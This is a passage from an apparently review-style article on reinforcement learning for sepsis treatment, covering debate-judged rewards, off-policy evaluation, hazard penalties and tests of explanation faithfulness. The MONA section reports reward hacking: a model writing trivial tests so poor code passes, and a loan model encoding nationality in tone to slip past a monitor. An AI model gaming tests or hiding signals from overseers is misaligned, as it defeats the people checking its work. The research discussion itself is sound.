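The last column matters most, because it compares what the agent gains from a single choice. The task reward is 30 points higher for survival than for death. At λ = 0.5, raising a patient's chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.15 points, while winning a debate instead of drawing it is worth 2.5. Slightly more than 6% of the patients in the data died. So even at λ = 0.25, the lowest mixed setting that Sukovic and Radanovic tested, winning one debate adds nearly as much reward as removing the average patient's entire risk of death.

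In practice, the two rewards may conflict less sharply than this, because doses that doctors favour are often good for survival too. The policies also agree on many doses, and those steps earn no debate points.

Two other settings make λ even harder to interpret. The researchers keep Q roughly between −20 and +20 by penalising values outside that range and clipping the slower copy's estimates. At λ = 1, four won debates are almost enough to reach the limit, so Q can hardly differ between a dose that leads to five wins and one that leads to ten. They also varied the number of recorded rewards that the target adds up before using the network's estimate, with six for the baseline, three for the mixed policies and one for λ = 1. Differences between the policies may therefore not be due to λ alone.

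Xu and colleagues say that medical rewards often have the opposite imbalance, with a final reward that far outweighs everything else, and that researchers rarely justify their weights. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, in *Reward the Reward Designer*, call reward design the bottleneck for this kind of work and want researchers to publish and benchmark it in its own right. It would help if researchers using a mixed reward published the exchange rate in the last column along with λ, because a doctor can judge whether to trade 17 percentage points of survival for a better-supported dose but can hardly judge a λ of 0.5.

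### How the policies changed

The new policy and the baseline chose the same action in 49% of cases when λ was 0.25, 40% when it was 0.5, 36% when it was 0.75 and 35% when it was 1. When they chose differently, the judge preferred the new policy's action more often as λ rose. Sukovic and Radanovic give these preference rates only in a graph, but they describe the new policies as highly favoured. Debates limited to four readings produced the same pattern.

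Half the doses had already changed at λ = 0.25, which fits the exchange rates in the table, but some might have changed through retraining alone. When Gottesman and colleagues retrained a sepsis policy on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the method that grouped similar patients, the new policies agreed with the original on 26% of treatments. Their method was cruder than a neural network, so the figure may not apply here. A fair control would be to retrain the baseline at λ = 0 and count how often the two baselines disagree.

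The judge's approval is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge supplied the reward used in training. It shows that training achieved its target, but a different judge or a doctor might not share its preferences.

The researchers next tested how much is lost by judging doses on six readings. They trained another judge on the full state of 44 features and used its verdicts instead of the debates to train a new set of policies. They called a policy *aligned* on a test case if it gave the doctor's action a Q-value at least as high as that of a random alternative. Policies trained on debates were aligned about as often as those trained with the full-state judge. Estimated performance was also similar, although the full-state policies gained an advantage as λ increased.

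Sukovic and Radanovic conclude that debates bring out the information that matters most for evaluating a decision. That may be true, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Both judges learned to prefer the doctor's dose, so both push the policy towards what doctors usually do, and such a policy would easily rank the doctor's dose above a random one. To separate the two explanations, one could train another set of policies with a judge that sees six random readings and no debate. If those policies were equally well aligned, the debates would have contributed little.

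### Testing the claim that performance hardly suffers

According to Sukovic and Radanovic, the judge highly favours the new policies, "while hardly sacrificing any performance". Even the policy trained on debates alone stayed competitive, though it was never rewarded for patient survival. None of these policies was used to treat patients, so the performance claim depends on off-policy evaluation, which uses records of someone else's decisions to estimate how well a policy would do.

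The method they use, weighted importance sampling (WIS), relies on patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. The estimate is

V = Σ wᵢ·Rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Rᵢ is the return for patient i. The weight wᵢ is the product, over every step of the patient's stay, of

(probability that the policy takes the recorded action) / (probability that doctors take it)

Suppose a patient stayed for two steps, and the policy would have chosen the doctor's dose both times. If doctors give the first dose to 50% of similar patients and the second to 25%, the weight is 1 / (0.5 × 0.25), or 8. This patient represents eight similar ones, most of whom received a different dose at one or both steps. If the policy would have chosen differently at either step, the weight is 0, which excludes the patient.

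Ordinary importance sampling divides by the number of patients instead of the sum of the weights. Its estimates are right on average, but Gottesman and colleagues found that in the sepsis data they could fall outside the possible range of values by many orders of magnitude. Estimates from weighted importance sampling (WIS) vary less. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes WIS as "biased but consistent", meaning that its error shrinks toward zero as the number of records grows.

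For sepsis, however, very few records match a policy closely enough to count. If a policy matched the doctor's dose 40% of the time at each step, independently, it would match every dose in 16% of two-step stays but in fewer than one in 100,000 thirteen-step stays. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 test patients, but only 25 on average had a weight above zero under their learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even for a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients counted. A policy of never treating anyone also ranked above all the others on one weighted estimate, because the patients who matched it were those who had never needed treatment.

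Sukovic and Radanovic set aside 15% of their patients for testing, or about 2,800. If the same proportion of them counted, each estimate would depend on roughly 18 patients, of whom one might have died. They sensibly scored every policy the same way whatever its λ, at +1 for survival and −1 for death. But one extra death among 18 equally weighted patients would lower the score by 0.11, about as much as a policy that raised the death rate from 6% to 12%. They averaged over five training runs, but this doesn't increase the number of patients.

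The weights are also uncertain, because nobody knows the true probability that doctors would choose a given dose. The researchers estimated it with a small network trained to imitate the doctors. If this network underestimated every probability by 20%, the weight for a thirteen-step stay would be about 18 times too large.

Sukovic and Radanovic also plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose doctors gave. For all their policies, mortality was lowest when the difference was near zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), which they build on, had used the same kind of plot as a sign that its learned policy might be valid.

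Gottesman and colleagues also drew this plot for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave any treatment. Both produced a U-shaped curve like the one for their learned policy, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. Under the no-treatment policy, the difference between the given and recommended doses is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often. The other curves look similar because most of the levels into which researchers divide the doses are tiny compared with the largest doses, so almost any recommendation is close to zero on the plot's scale.

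Neither test could reliably have detected a serious loss in performance, so the claim that performance hardly suffers could still be true but is not established. The same doubt applies to favorable results from other projects. Xu and colleagues, for example, report WIS scores 60% to 77% above the clinicians' on three intensive-care tasks.

### How far the method is imitation

The judge learned from data in which the doctor's recorded dose always counted as the right answer, and every training debate compares that dose with the baseline's. When the two differ, the agent is usually rewarded for choosing the doctor's dose. Much of the debate reward is therefore a bonus for agreeing with doctors, which raises the question of why the researchers didn't simply train a policy to copy them, as Lan and colleagues did.

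The method differs from copying in two ways. The judge favours doses that doctors often give, so one doctor's odd decision may lose its debate, whereas an agent that copies individual decisions would learn from it too. The task reward can also pull the policy away from common practice, at least when λ is small. The objection concerns the labels more than the method. If doctors compared doses after seeing the evidence for each, the same training procedure would reward the doses they found better justified, including ones they rarely give.

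With the labels that Sukovic and Radanovic used, the debate reward mostly teaches the policy to follow typical practice. The decisive experiment would replace this reward with a bonus for matching the doctor's dose, weighted so that the policy departs from the baseline as often as it does with the debate reward. If the judge rated the resulting policy just as highly, the debates would be useful for finding evidence but unnecessary for training.

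A policy can reasonably stay close to what doctors do. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this because records don't show the effects of treatments that nobody tried. They suggest using these programs to find the best of the decisions that doctors already make, so that clinicians can "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". Such a policy also matches more of the recorded stays, which makes its performance easier to estimate. But the judge's labels don't distinguish doctors' best decisions from the ones they make when tired.

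Yu and Huang instead use inverse reinforcement learning to infer the goals doctors seem to pursue. The method adjusts the weights on indicators such as organ failure, lactate and blood pressure to work out the reward behind the doctors' decisions. This gives the policy more freedom than copying doses would, but it still relies on doctors' behaviour as a guide to the right goals.

### Penalising named hazards

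Experts may find it easier to agree on what is clearly wrong than on the best dose. Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, and counted how often doctors had chosen the hazardous action when the situation arose:

| Situation | Hazardous action | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
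| Mean blood pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of retained fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 37.4% |

The researchers then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points, chosen by trial and error, for each hazardous decision. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions. The original program would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors. The retrained program recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, perhaps because the penalty discouraged leaving low blood pressure untreated.

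A reviewer can check a hazard in seconds because its conditions are on the chart. Experts set those conditions independently of the program, much as regulators cap a borrower's debt. By this standard, some of the doctors' own decisions count as wrong, which never happens under the debate judge's labels. But the penalty evidently left most of the hazardous recommendations in place, whereas blocking them would have removed them all. Blocking might be too strict, since doctors may have had good reasons to tolerate low blood pressure. The list of hazards also gives no guidance on which of the remaining doses to choose.

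The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues point out that some fall was inevitable, because the new reward subtracts points that the old one did not. The estimates are also suspicious because of the death rates they imply. If survival scores +100 and death −100, as in the original AI Clinician, a value of 99.5 implies that almost nobody would die under the program, and a value of 0 implies that half the doctors' patients died. Mortality was 21% in the sepsis data that Gottesman and colleagues took from the same database.

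### Rewards learned from discharge summaries

Doctors also record what they think of a treatment after it ends. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the discharge summaries for 25,370 intensive-care stays and score each stay from 1 (death after a rapid and perhaps preventable decline) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. The model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (a weighted kappa of 0.910 versus 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement).

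The researchers then paired better stays with worse ones and trained a network to assign a reward to each state and dose. The better stay's rewards had to add up to more than the worse stay's, by a wider margin when the stays' scores were further apart. Pairs counted for less if the summaries contained little about sepsis.

These labels don't assume that doctors' doses are always right, since a stay that went badly counts against the doses given in it. But the doctor writes the summary knowing how the patient fared, so a risky dose that turned out well may get credit it doesn't deserve. The learned reward also comes without evidence, so a reviewer has nothing to check at the bedside.

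Tan and colleagues evaluated the resulting policy by measuring how patients fared when doctors' doses were further from its recommendations. This resembles the U-shaped plots, but they adjusted for age, severity and other illnesses, and used a random policy as a control. Disagreement with the new policy predicted death about as strongly as disagreement with policies trained on survival (coefficients of 0.48 and 0.50), and was more strongly associated with slow recovery from shock and fewer days free of organ support. Disagreement with the random policy showed only weak or inconsistent associations. The overall pattern also held, in weaker form, among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam. Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations, so they don't establish that following the policy would help patients.

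### Approving each step by foresight

All the policies so far learn from rewards added up over the whole stay. An agent trained this way can take a step now because of what it makes possible later. This lets it learn long-term treatment, but it can also learn a plan that scores well for reasons nobody intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the agent follows an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two of its steps.

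MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses each action to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Nothing that happens after the action affects its reward. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

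Farquhar and colleagues compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In two of them, a language model took two steps, and both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the second step could influence the first step.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a program and then code to pass them. It earned points for tests that were correct, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass them. Its rewards were high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards in training and wrote better code.

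In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the training data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with the same income and expenses. Changing only the nationality on the applications made this model's performance collapse but did not affect the MONA model's.

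The last task was a small grid game in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game once it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to cover the camera's view with one box to score twice, but the MONA agent did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference with the researchers' public code.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the loan model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. MONA also does not prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that looks up the expected answer to each test.

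MONA also reduces performance, because an agent that can't learn from later outcomes will miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant, and that an agent trained with MONA would probably never have found. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, and proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. In sepsis, the agent might miss a treatment that works for reasons no doctor yet understands, though such a treatment would be hard to justify at the bedside anyway.

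### When defensible steps make an indefensible course

In the loan task, the two steps together rejected people for being English. A reviewer who looked at either step alone would have found little to object to, because the summary didn't mention nationality and the decision followed from the summary. The researchers found the fault only when they changed the nationality and ran both steps again.

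The sepsis debates could have a similar problem, because the judge compares doses one step at a time while the agent plans over the whole stay. The debate reward meets one of MONA's conditions, since the judge never sees the outcome. But Q-learning still lets the agent choose a dose because it will make later debates easier to win. Training the policy only on the reward for the current step would remove that incentive. It would also bring the policy closer to imitation, because the only foresight left would be the doctors' own when they chose their doses.

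A policy can also produce a bad course of treatment without planning it. Suppose a patient is passing little urine, and every four hours the policy recommends the highest level of fluids, which is just over 240 millilitres an hour, or almost a litre per step. Low urine output is a common reason to give fluid, so the first few doses may be easy to defend. But if the patient retains most of the fluid, they will be carrying more than 10 litres of it within two days, and the next dose may be the fourth hazard on Festor and colleagues' list.

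An opponent in the debate could point this out, since the cumulative fluid balance is one of the 44 features. But the judge might still approve the dose, because it learned from doctors, who gave the maximum dose in 37% of such situations. MONA removes the agent's incentive to exploit an overseer over several steps, but it relies on the overseer to foresee the consequences of each action. It would not prevent this problem if the overseer approved each litre without thinking about the next one.

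One remedy is to give the reviewer a larger decision to judge. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. The four-hour step comes only from how researchers divided up the records, so a doctor could instead review a plan for the next day, while two agents debate where it would leave the patient's fluid balance. The agent defending the plan would then have to justify the fifth litre of fluid together with the first.

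## Checking that the evidence reflects how the policy decides

A doctor may approve a dose based on evidence that played no part in the policy's choice. Sukovic and Radanovic's arguing agents have no access to the policy, so two policies that recommend the same dose over the same alternative would get the same defence, apart from random variation. This would be true even if one policy had learned to keep patients alive and the other had learned only to win debates.

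Training creates some link between the evidence and the choice, since a policy rewarded for winning debates may learn to respond to some of the readings that win them. But this doesn't show which readings determined the dose for a particular patient, and the comparison with SHAP suggested that influential readings often differ from persuasive ones.

### When faithfulness matters

When a doctor only has to approve one dose, there is a good case that faithfulness doesn't matter, because the facts on the chart can justify the dose whatever led the program to recommend it.

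However, doctors seldom rely on the readings alone. They also give the program's dose recommendation some weight because the program has a good record. If the recommendation depended on chloride, it deserves less weight, but a doctor shown evidence about blood pressure would not know this. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) holds that an explanation must be faithful if a clinician uses it to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence.

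The law sometimes requires an explanation to reflect how the decision was made. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant their principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires these to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". As Shanklin and colleagues recount, one purpose was to discourage discrimination. A lender who could give any respectable reason could hide that it had refused someone because of race.

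Faithfulness matters much more when the doctor wants to predict what the program will do next. If she reads that it raised the dose because of high lactate, she will expect it to do the same for the next patient with high lactate. She may then fail to notice when it treats a patient differently.

### Two tests of a single decision

Suppose a policy raises the vasopressor dose by one level whenever mean blood pressure is below 65, and otherwise leaves the dose alone. A patient has a mean pressure of 58 and a lactate of 5, which is well above normal. The policy raises the dose, and the justification cites the lactate. Many doctors would find this justification plausible, even though the policy never used lactate.

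The *deletion test* changes the cited features:

1. Record the action that the policy chooses in the actual state.
2. Replace the values of the cited features and leave the others as they are.
3. Run the policy on the altered state and see whether the action changes.
4. Repeat with other replacement values and count how often it changes.

The policy still raises the dose even if we lower this patient's lactate to 1.5. Raising blood pressure, which the justification doesn't cite, from 58 to 75 would stop the increase, but raising it only to 62 would not, so testing a single replacement value isn't enough.

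The *sufficiency test* does the reverse. It keeps the cited features at their actual values, draws new values for all the others from patient records, and counts how often the action stays the same:

sufficiency(E) = (1/N) · Σ 1[π(s̃ᵢ) = π(s)]

Here E is the set of cited features, π(s) is the action the policy chooses in the actual state s, and s̃ᵢ is the i-th of N altered states. Each term in the sum is 1 if the policy chooses the same action in s̃ᵢ as in s, and 0 if it doesn't.

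Suppose mean pressure is below 65 in 20% of the recorded steps. If we hold lactate at 5 and draw the other readings at random, the policy raises the dose 20% of the time. It would do so just as often with nothing held fixed, so the lactate reading contributes nothing. If we instead hold mean pressure at 58, the policy raises the dose every time. We need the comparison with nothing held fixed because almost any evidence would score near 90% for a policy that raised the dose for 90% of patients.

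Many models output a probability p for their chosen answer instead of a single action. Shanklin and colleagues set out the usual formulas for these, which come from DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = p(whole input) − p(input without E)

sufficiency = p(whole input) − p(E alone)

A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness, a deletion test. It should score low on this version of sufficiency because the cited features alone should preserve most of the probability.

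*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers commonly remove the features or time steps that an explanation identifies as critical and measure how much the agent's performance falls. This helps show what the agent needs to do well, but it is a less direct check on the stated reason for a decision, since removing a reading might change the dose without changing how the patient fares.

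For debate evidence, it makes sense to test only the three of the six readings that support the recommendation, because the other three come from the agent defending the other dose.

### When the tests disagree

Suppose a more complicated policy raises the dose if either of two conditions holds:

- blood pressure is low and the heart rate is high
- lactate is high and urine output is low.

This patient's blood pressure, heart rate, lactate and urine output are all abnormal. One justification for raising the dose cites blood pressure and heart rate. It passes the sufficiency test because those two readings are enough for the policy to raise the dose, whatever the others are. But it fails the deletion test because, if we made those two readings normal, the policy would still raise the dose because of the patient's lactate and urine output.

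Another justification cites blood pressure and lactate. It passes the deletion test, because setting both to normal makes both conditions false. But it fails the sufficiency test, because neither condition holds when the other two readings are set to normal. The two tests therefore rank these justifications in opposite orders.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that this can happen between any two of three common measures of faithfulness. They argue that the measures disagree because a list of features is ambiguous. It could mean that the decision depended on those features, or that the features were enough to produce it. A designer has to choose one meaning and test the evidence against it. A doctor who wants to predict the program's next recommendation needs evidence that passes the sufficiency test.

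A designer can also check the tests themselves. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) measures how often a test gives a faithful explanation a better score than an unfaithful one. Chan and colleagues proposed this measure, called *diagnosticity*. It requires cases in which the right answer is known. For sepsis, a designer could write a few hundred artificial policies with simple rules, like the blood pressure threshold, and count how often each test gives the true reason a better score than a false one.

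### Patients who could not exist

Like a search for counterfactual states, both tests can produce patients who could not exist. For example, if we change only the mean blood pressure, the patient may have an impossible combination of pressures. The policy might then change its action arbitrarily, and we would learn little about whether it relied on the reading.

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, showed how much the choice of replacement values can matter. They covered the whole screen, uncovered the pixels that a saliency map rated most relevant, and measured how quickly the agent's value for its original action recovered. In Pac-Man, the Occlusion Sensitivity method scored 3.08 when they covered the screen in black, against 0.53 for random maps. When they used random colours, it scored 0.54, against 0.85 for random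 maps. The method itself finds relevant areas by covering parts of the screen in black, and the pattern reversed when the researchers changed this to grey.

Drawing replacement values only from similar patients, the obvious remedy, can give credit to a reading that the policy ignores, as can happen with Shapley values. If 45% of patients with a lactate near 5 also have a mean pressure below 65, the sufficiency of lactate rises from 20% to 45%. The higher figure is fair if the doctor only wants a rough guide to what the policy will do, but lactate is still not the reason for the policy's decision.

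Realistic replacements can also hide the true reason. If we redraw mean pressure to fit the patient's systolic and diastolic pressures, we get a value close to 58 again, and the policy still raises the dose. The deletion test would then reject blood pressure as the reason. We can avoid this by changing all three pressures together. Lenders face a similar problem. Shanklin and colleagues describe a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that groups related features, such as several measures of credit history, before selecting reasons.

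Even 240,000 recorded steps provide few examples of each combination of readings when the justification cites several. Dividing each of six readings into five bands gives 15,625 combinations, or an average of about 15 recorded steps for each. Some would have hundreds and many would have none.

### Whether the reasons stay stable

A stability test repeats the selection of evidence in neighbouring states. We change the patient's readings slightly, by about as much as a repeated measurement might differ, and keep the altered states in which the policy chooses the same dose. We then select evidence for each one and compare it with the original:

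overlap = |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|

The overlap between two sets of features is the number that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of six that share four features have an overlap of 4/8, or 0.5. A low overlap suggests that the selection is somewhat arbitrary, although the reasons should change if the patient has moved from one of the policy's conditions to another.

High overlap doesn't show that the evidence is faithful. In the one-threshold example, the arguing agents might cite lactate in every neighbouring state and get a perfect score.

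Successive steps can reveal more. Suppose that four hours later the patient's mean pressure is 70, his lactate is still 5, and the policy leaves the dose unchanged. If high lactate had been the reason for the first increase, the dose should have gone up again. The doctor can see this on an ordinary chart, without any altered patients.

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) measures faithfulness at every time step and averages the scores over whole episodes. This average can hide the failure that matters most. A justification that fails at one step in thirteen still scores 92%, even if the program changed the dose at that step.

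For the policy with a single threshold, the tests give these results:

| Test | Justification cites lactate | Justification cites blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cited reading | The dose still goes up | The increase stops once pressure reaches 65 |
| Hold the reading fixed and resample the rest | Same action 20% of the time, or 45% with similar patients | Same action 100% of the time |
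| Change the whole state slightly | Stable if the agents keep citing lactate | Stable if the agents keep citing blood pressure |
| Look at the next step | The reading is the same but the action differs | The reading and the action both change |

### What happened with saliency maps

An example from Atari video games shows why plausible evidence needs tests like these. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) used saliency maps to explain how agents played. One agent had learned a shot in Pong that its opponent couldn't return. At first, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But while the agent was lining up the shot, the maps highlighted little except its own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that it was exploiting the game's predictability.

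In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers tested such conclusions. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations themselves. They used a version of the Atari games that let them change the game's state, for example by moving an object. This produced more natural screens than the usual method of painting over pixels.

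The first explanation came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. People often said that agents learned to aim at a "tunnel" through the bricks, and the maps highlighted the tunnel. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting on the tunnel grew stronger or weaker depending on the tunnel's position. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Different changes to the score worsened the agent's play by different amounts, but the highlighting stayed almost the same. The maps also seemed to highlight enemies that came close to the player, but the measured highlighting had no substantial relationship with the enemies' distance from the player.

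Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't establish them. The Breakout map may still have been faithful, however. If the agent really treated a tunnel on the right differently from one on the left, the mistake was to infer a general strategy from the map. A doctor could make the same mistake by inferring a rule about lactate from one patient's evidence.

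Huber and colleagues later found faults in some of the maps too. They replaced an agent's learned network weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, which should change a faithful map a lot. Most methods passed, but maps from Noise Sensitivity, the method used in the 2017 work, changed relatively little when the output layer was random. The method measured changes in the outputs for all actions together, and the problem largely disappeared when the researchers measured only the change in the chosen action's output.

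In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) studied agents that scored well at Pong and whose saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. When the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agents couldn't even catch the ball. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so the agents had learned to use the paddle's position instead of the ball's. Hiding the paddle was in effect a deletion test, and it revealed a dependence that the maps had not made clear. The unfamiliar screen could also disrupt an agent, but the researchers corrected the problem by building agents that couldn't use the opponent's position, which supports their explanation.

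In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tried to make saliency maps more reliable. They added up the saliency of each object, such as the ball or a paddle, and tracked the totals throughout training. They compared agents under controlled conditions, repeated the main results with other saliency methods, and checked those results against the agents' behaviour. They found unintended strategies and agents that relied too heavily on redundant senses. But they agree that saliency alone can't show whether a policy uses a feature, which is why they included the behavioural tests.

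### Whether people can predict the agent

An explanation can pass every automated test and still not help the person reading it. Researchers can check whether it helps by asking people to predict what the agent will do. Most such studies have asked about the next action, but Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked people to identify the agent's goal, since agents learn to maximise reward over time.

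They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

- eating dots
- eating energy pills and the ghosts that these make edible
- surviving
- losing a life as quickly as possible.

One hundred participants each answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. In each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of the agent's decision, chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

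| Method | What participants saw | Accuracy | Accuracy when confident or very confident | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | Text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
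| SARFA | A saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants did better than guessing on every goal only with the videos. The reward summaries worked well mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life. Participants identified that goal 50.5% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other three. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could identify its goal from the minus sign. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal.

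Participants' confidence was an unreliable guide to their accuracy. With the videos, accuracy generally rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With descriptions of the next action, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right, worse than guessing. Participants also said they understood these descriptions almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. So if a doctor says she understands the program's evidence, that is weak proof that she does.

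Two earlier studies that Towers and colleagues discuss support the same conclusion. Septon and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two agents, and Huber and colleagues asked people which sources of reward mattered most to an agent. Towers and colleagues report that people in both studies performed poorly despite being highly confident.

The comparison is limited because some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and no group watched ordinary play without an explanation. The videos show what the agent does in similar situations, so people may have worked out its goal from its behaviour without learning anything about how it chose its actions.

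A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. SARFA was the best method in Huber and colleagues' benchmark for showing what made the agent prefer one action to another, but it came last in the study by Towers and colleagues. This is perhaps because the parts of the screen that people consider important for a given goal differ from those that networks use.

Researchers could run a similar test with sepsis evidence. One group of doctors would see ten recommendations with their evidence, and another would see the same recommendations without it. Both groups would then predict the program's dose for new patients. If the evidence is faithful and clear, the first group should predict more accurately. With the policy that uses only blood pressure, doctors who had read about lactate would probably do worse. They would expect a higher dose for a patient with a lactate of 5 and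 a mean pressure of 75, but the policy would not change the dose.

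## Testing justifications with expert reviewers

To learn whether seeing the evidence will help doctors treat their patients better, researchers have to show doctors advice and record what they decide, because tests with judge models and altered states don't measure this. Since 2023, two research groups, one based mainly in Pittsburgh and the other at Imperial College London, have run such studies for sepsis treatment.

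In their studies, doctors saw recommendations either alone or with feature rankings, results from similar patients or lists of options. None of the studies used evidence chosen by arguing agents, but they still show how expert reviewers behave, including how often reviewers accept advice they should have rejected (*over-reliance*).

### Ignoring, following and negotiating

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer hospital records and tested it with 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four real patients. The researchers chose moments when the program's recommendation differed from what doctors had most often done.

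Each clinician treated the first patient without advice and saw a recommendation in words for the second. For the third, the program added a chart of the five features that did most to place the patient in one of its 750 groups. For the fourth, it instead listed five possible treatments, with its score for each and how often doctors had chosen it. The clinicians fell into four groups:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did |
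|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without being influenced by the program |
| Negotiate | 12 | Adopted parts of a recommendation and changed or postponed the rest |
| Consider | 3 | Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted some part of every recommendation |

One negotiator was about to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give a little fluid as well. Another did not object to the vasopressor but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours.

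The sepsis debates fit this behaviour poorly because they compare whole actions. Six readings in favour of a combination of fluid and vasopressor may all concern the vasopressor. A doctor who wants to accept one half of the recommendation and change the other needs to know which half each reading supports.

The clinicians chose the program's treatment in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, and would have matched it in 33% without seeing it. Adding an explanation did not meaningfully change this rate, but it improved the clinicians' opinion of the advice. On seven-point scales, they rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful with the feature chart than without it, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, so growing familiarity with the program may explain part of these increases.

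The feature chart also confused some clinicians. One had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, but the chart listed blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, and the clinician spent extra effort guessing at the reasoning. Another rejected the advice because he or she could not see why low urea nitrogen would favour fluids over vasopressors. The chart could not have resolved that question because it showed only how the program had classified the patient.

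Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want more information from the bedside. They might raise the patient's legs to see whether extra blood returning to the heart helped, or look at the heart with ultrasound. A doctor who has just done either test has better evidence about giving fluid than anything in the 44 features, and she could reasonably overrule a justification that leaves out the result.

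### How far explanations move the dose

A choice between "increase" and "decrease" can hide a small influence, so Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors for exact doses. Each doctor treated 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. The doctors saw some patients with no additional information and others with one of three kinds. Because different doctors saw the same patient in different ways, the researchers could measure how far each kind of information moved the dose:

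| Additional information | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given to similar patients | 70 | 0.04 |
| The program's recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| The recommendation and five important features | 85 | 0.05 |

The recommendation moved doses significantly, with or without the explanation. The shift from seeing other doctors' doses was not significant.

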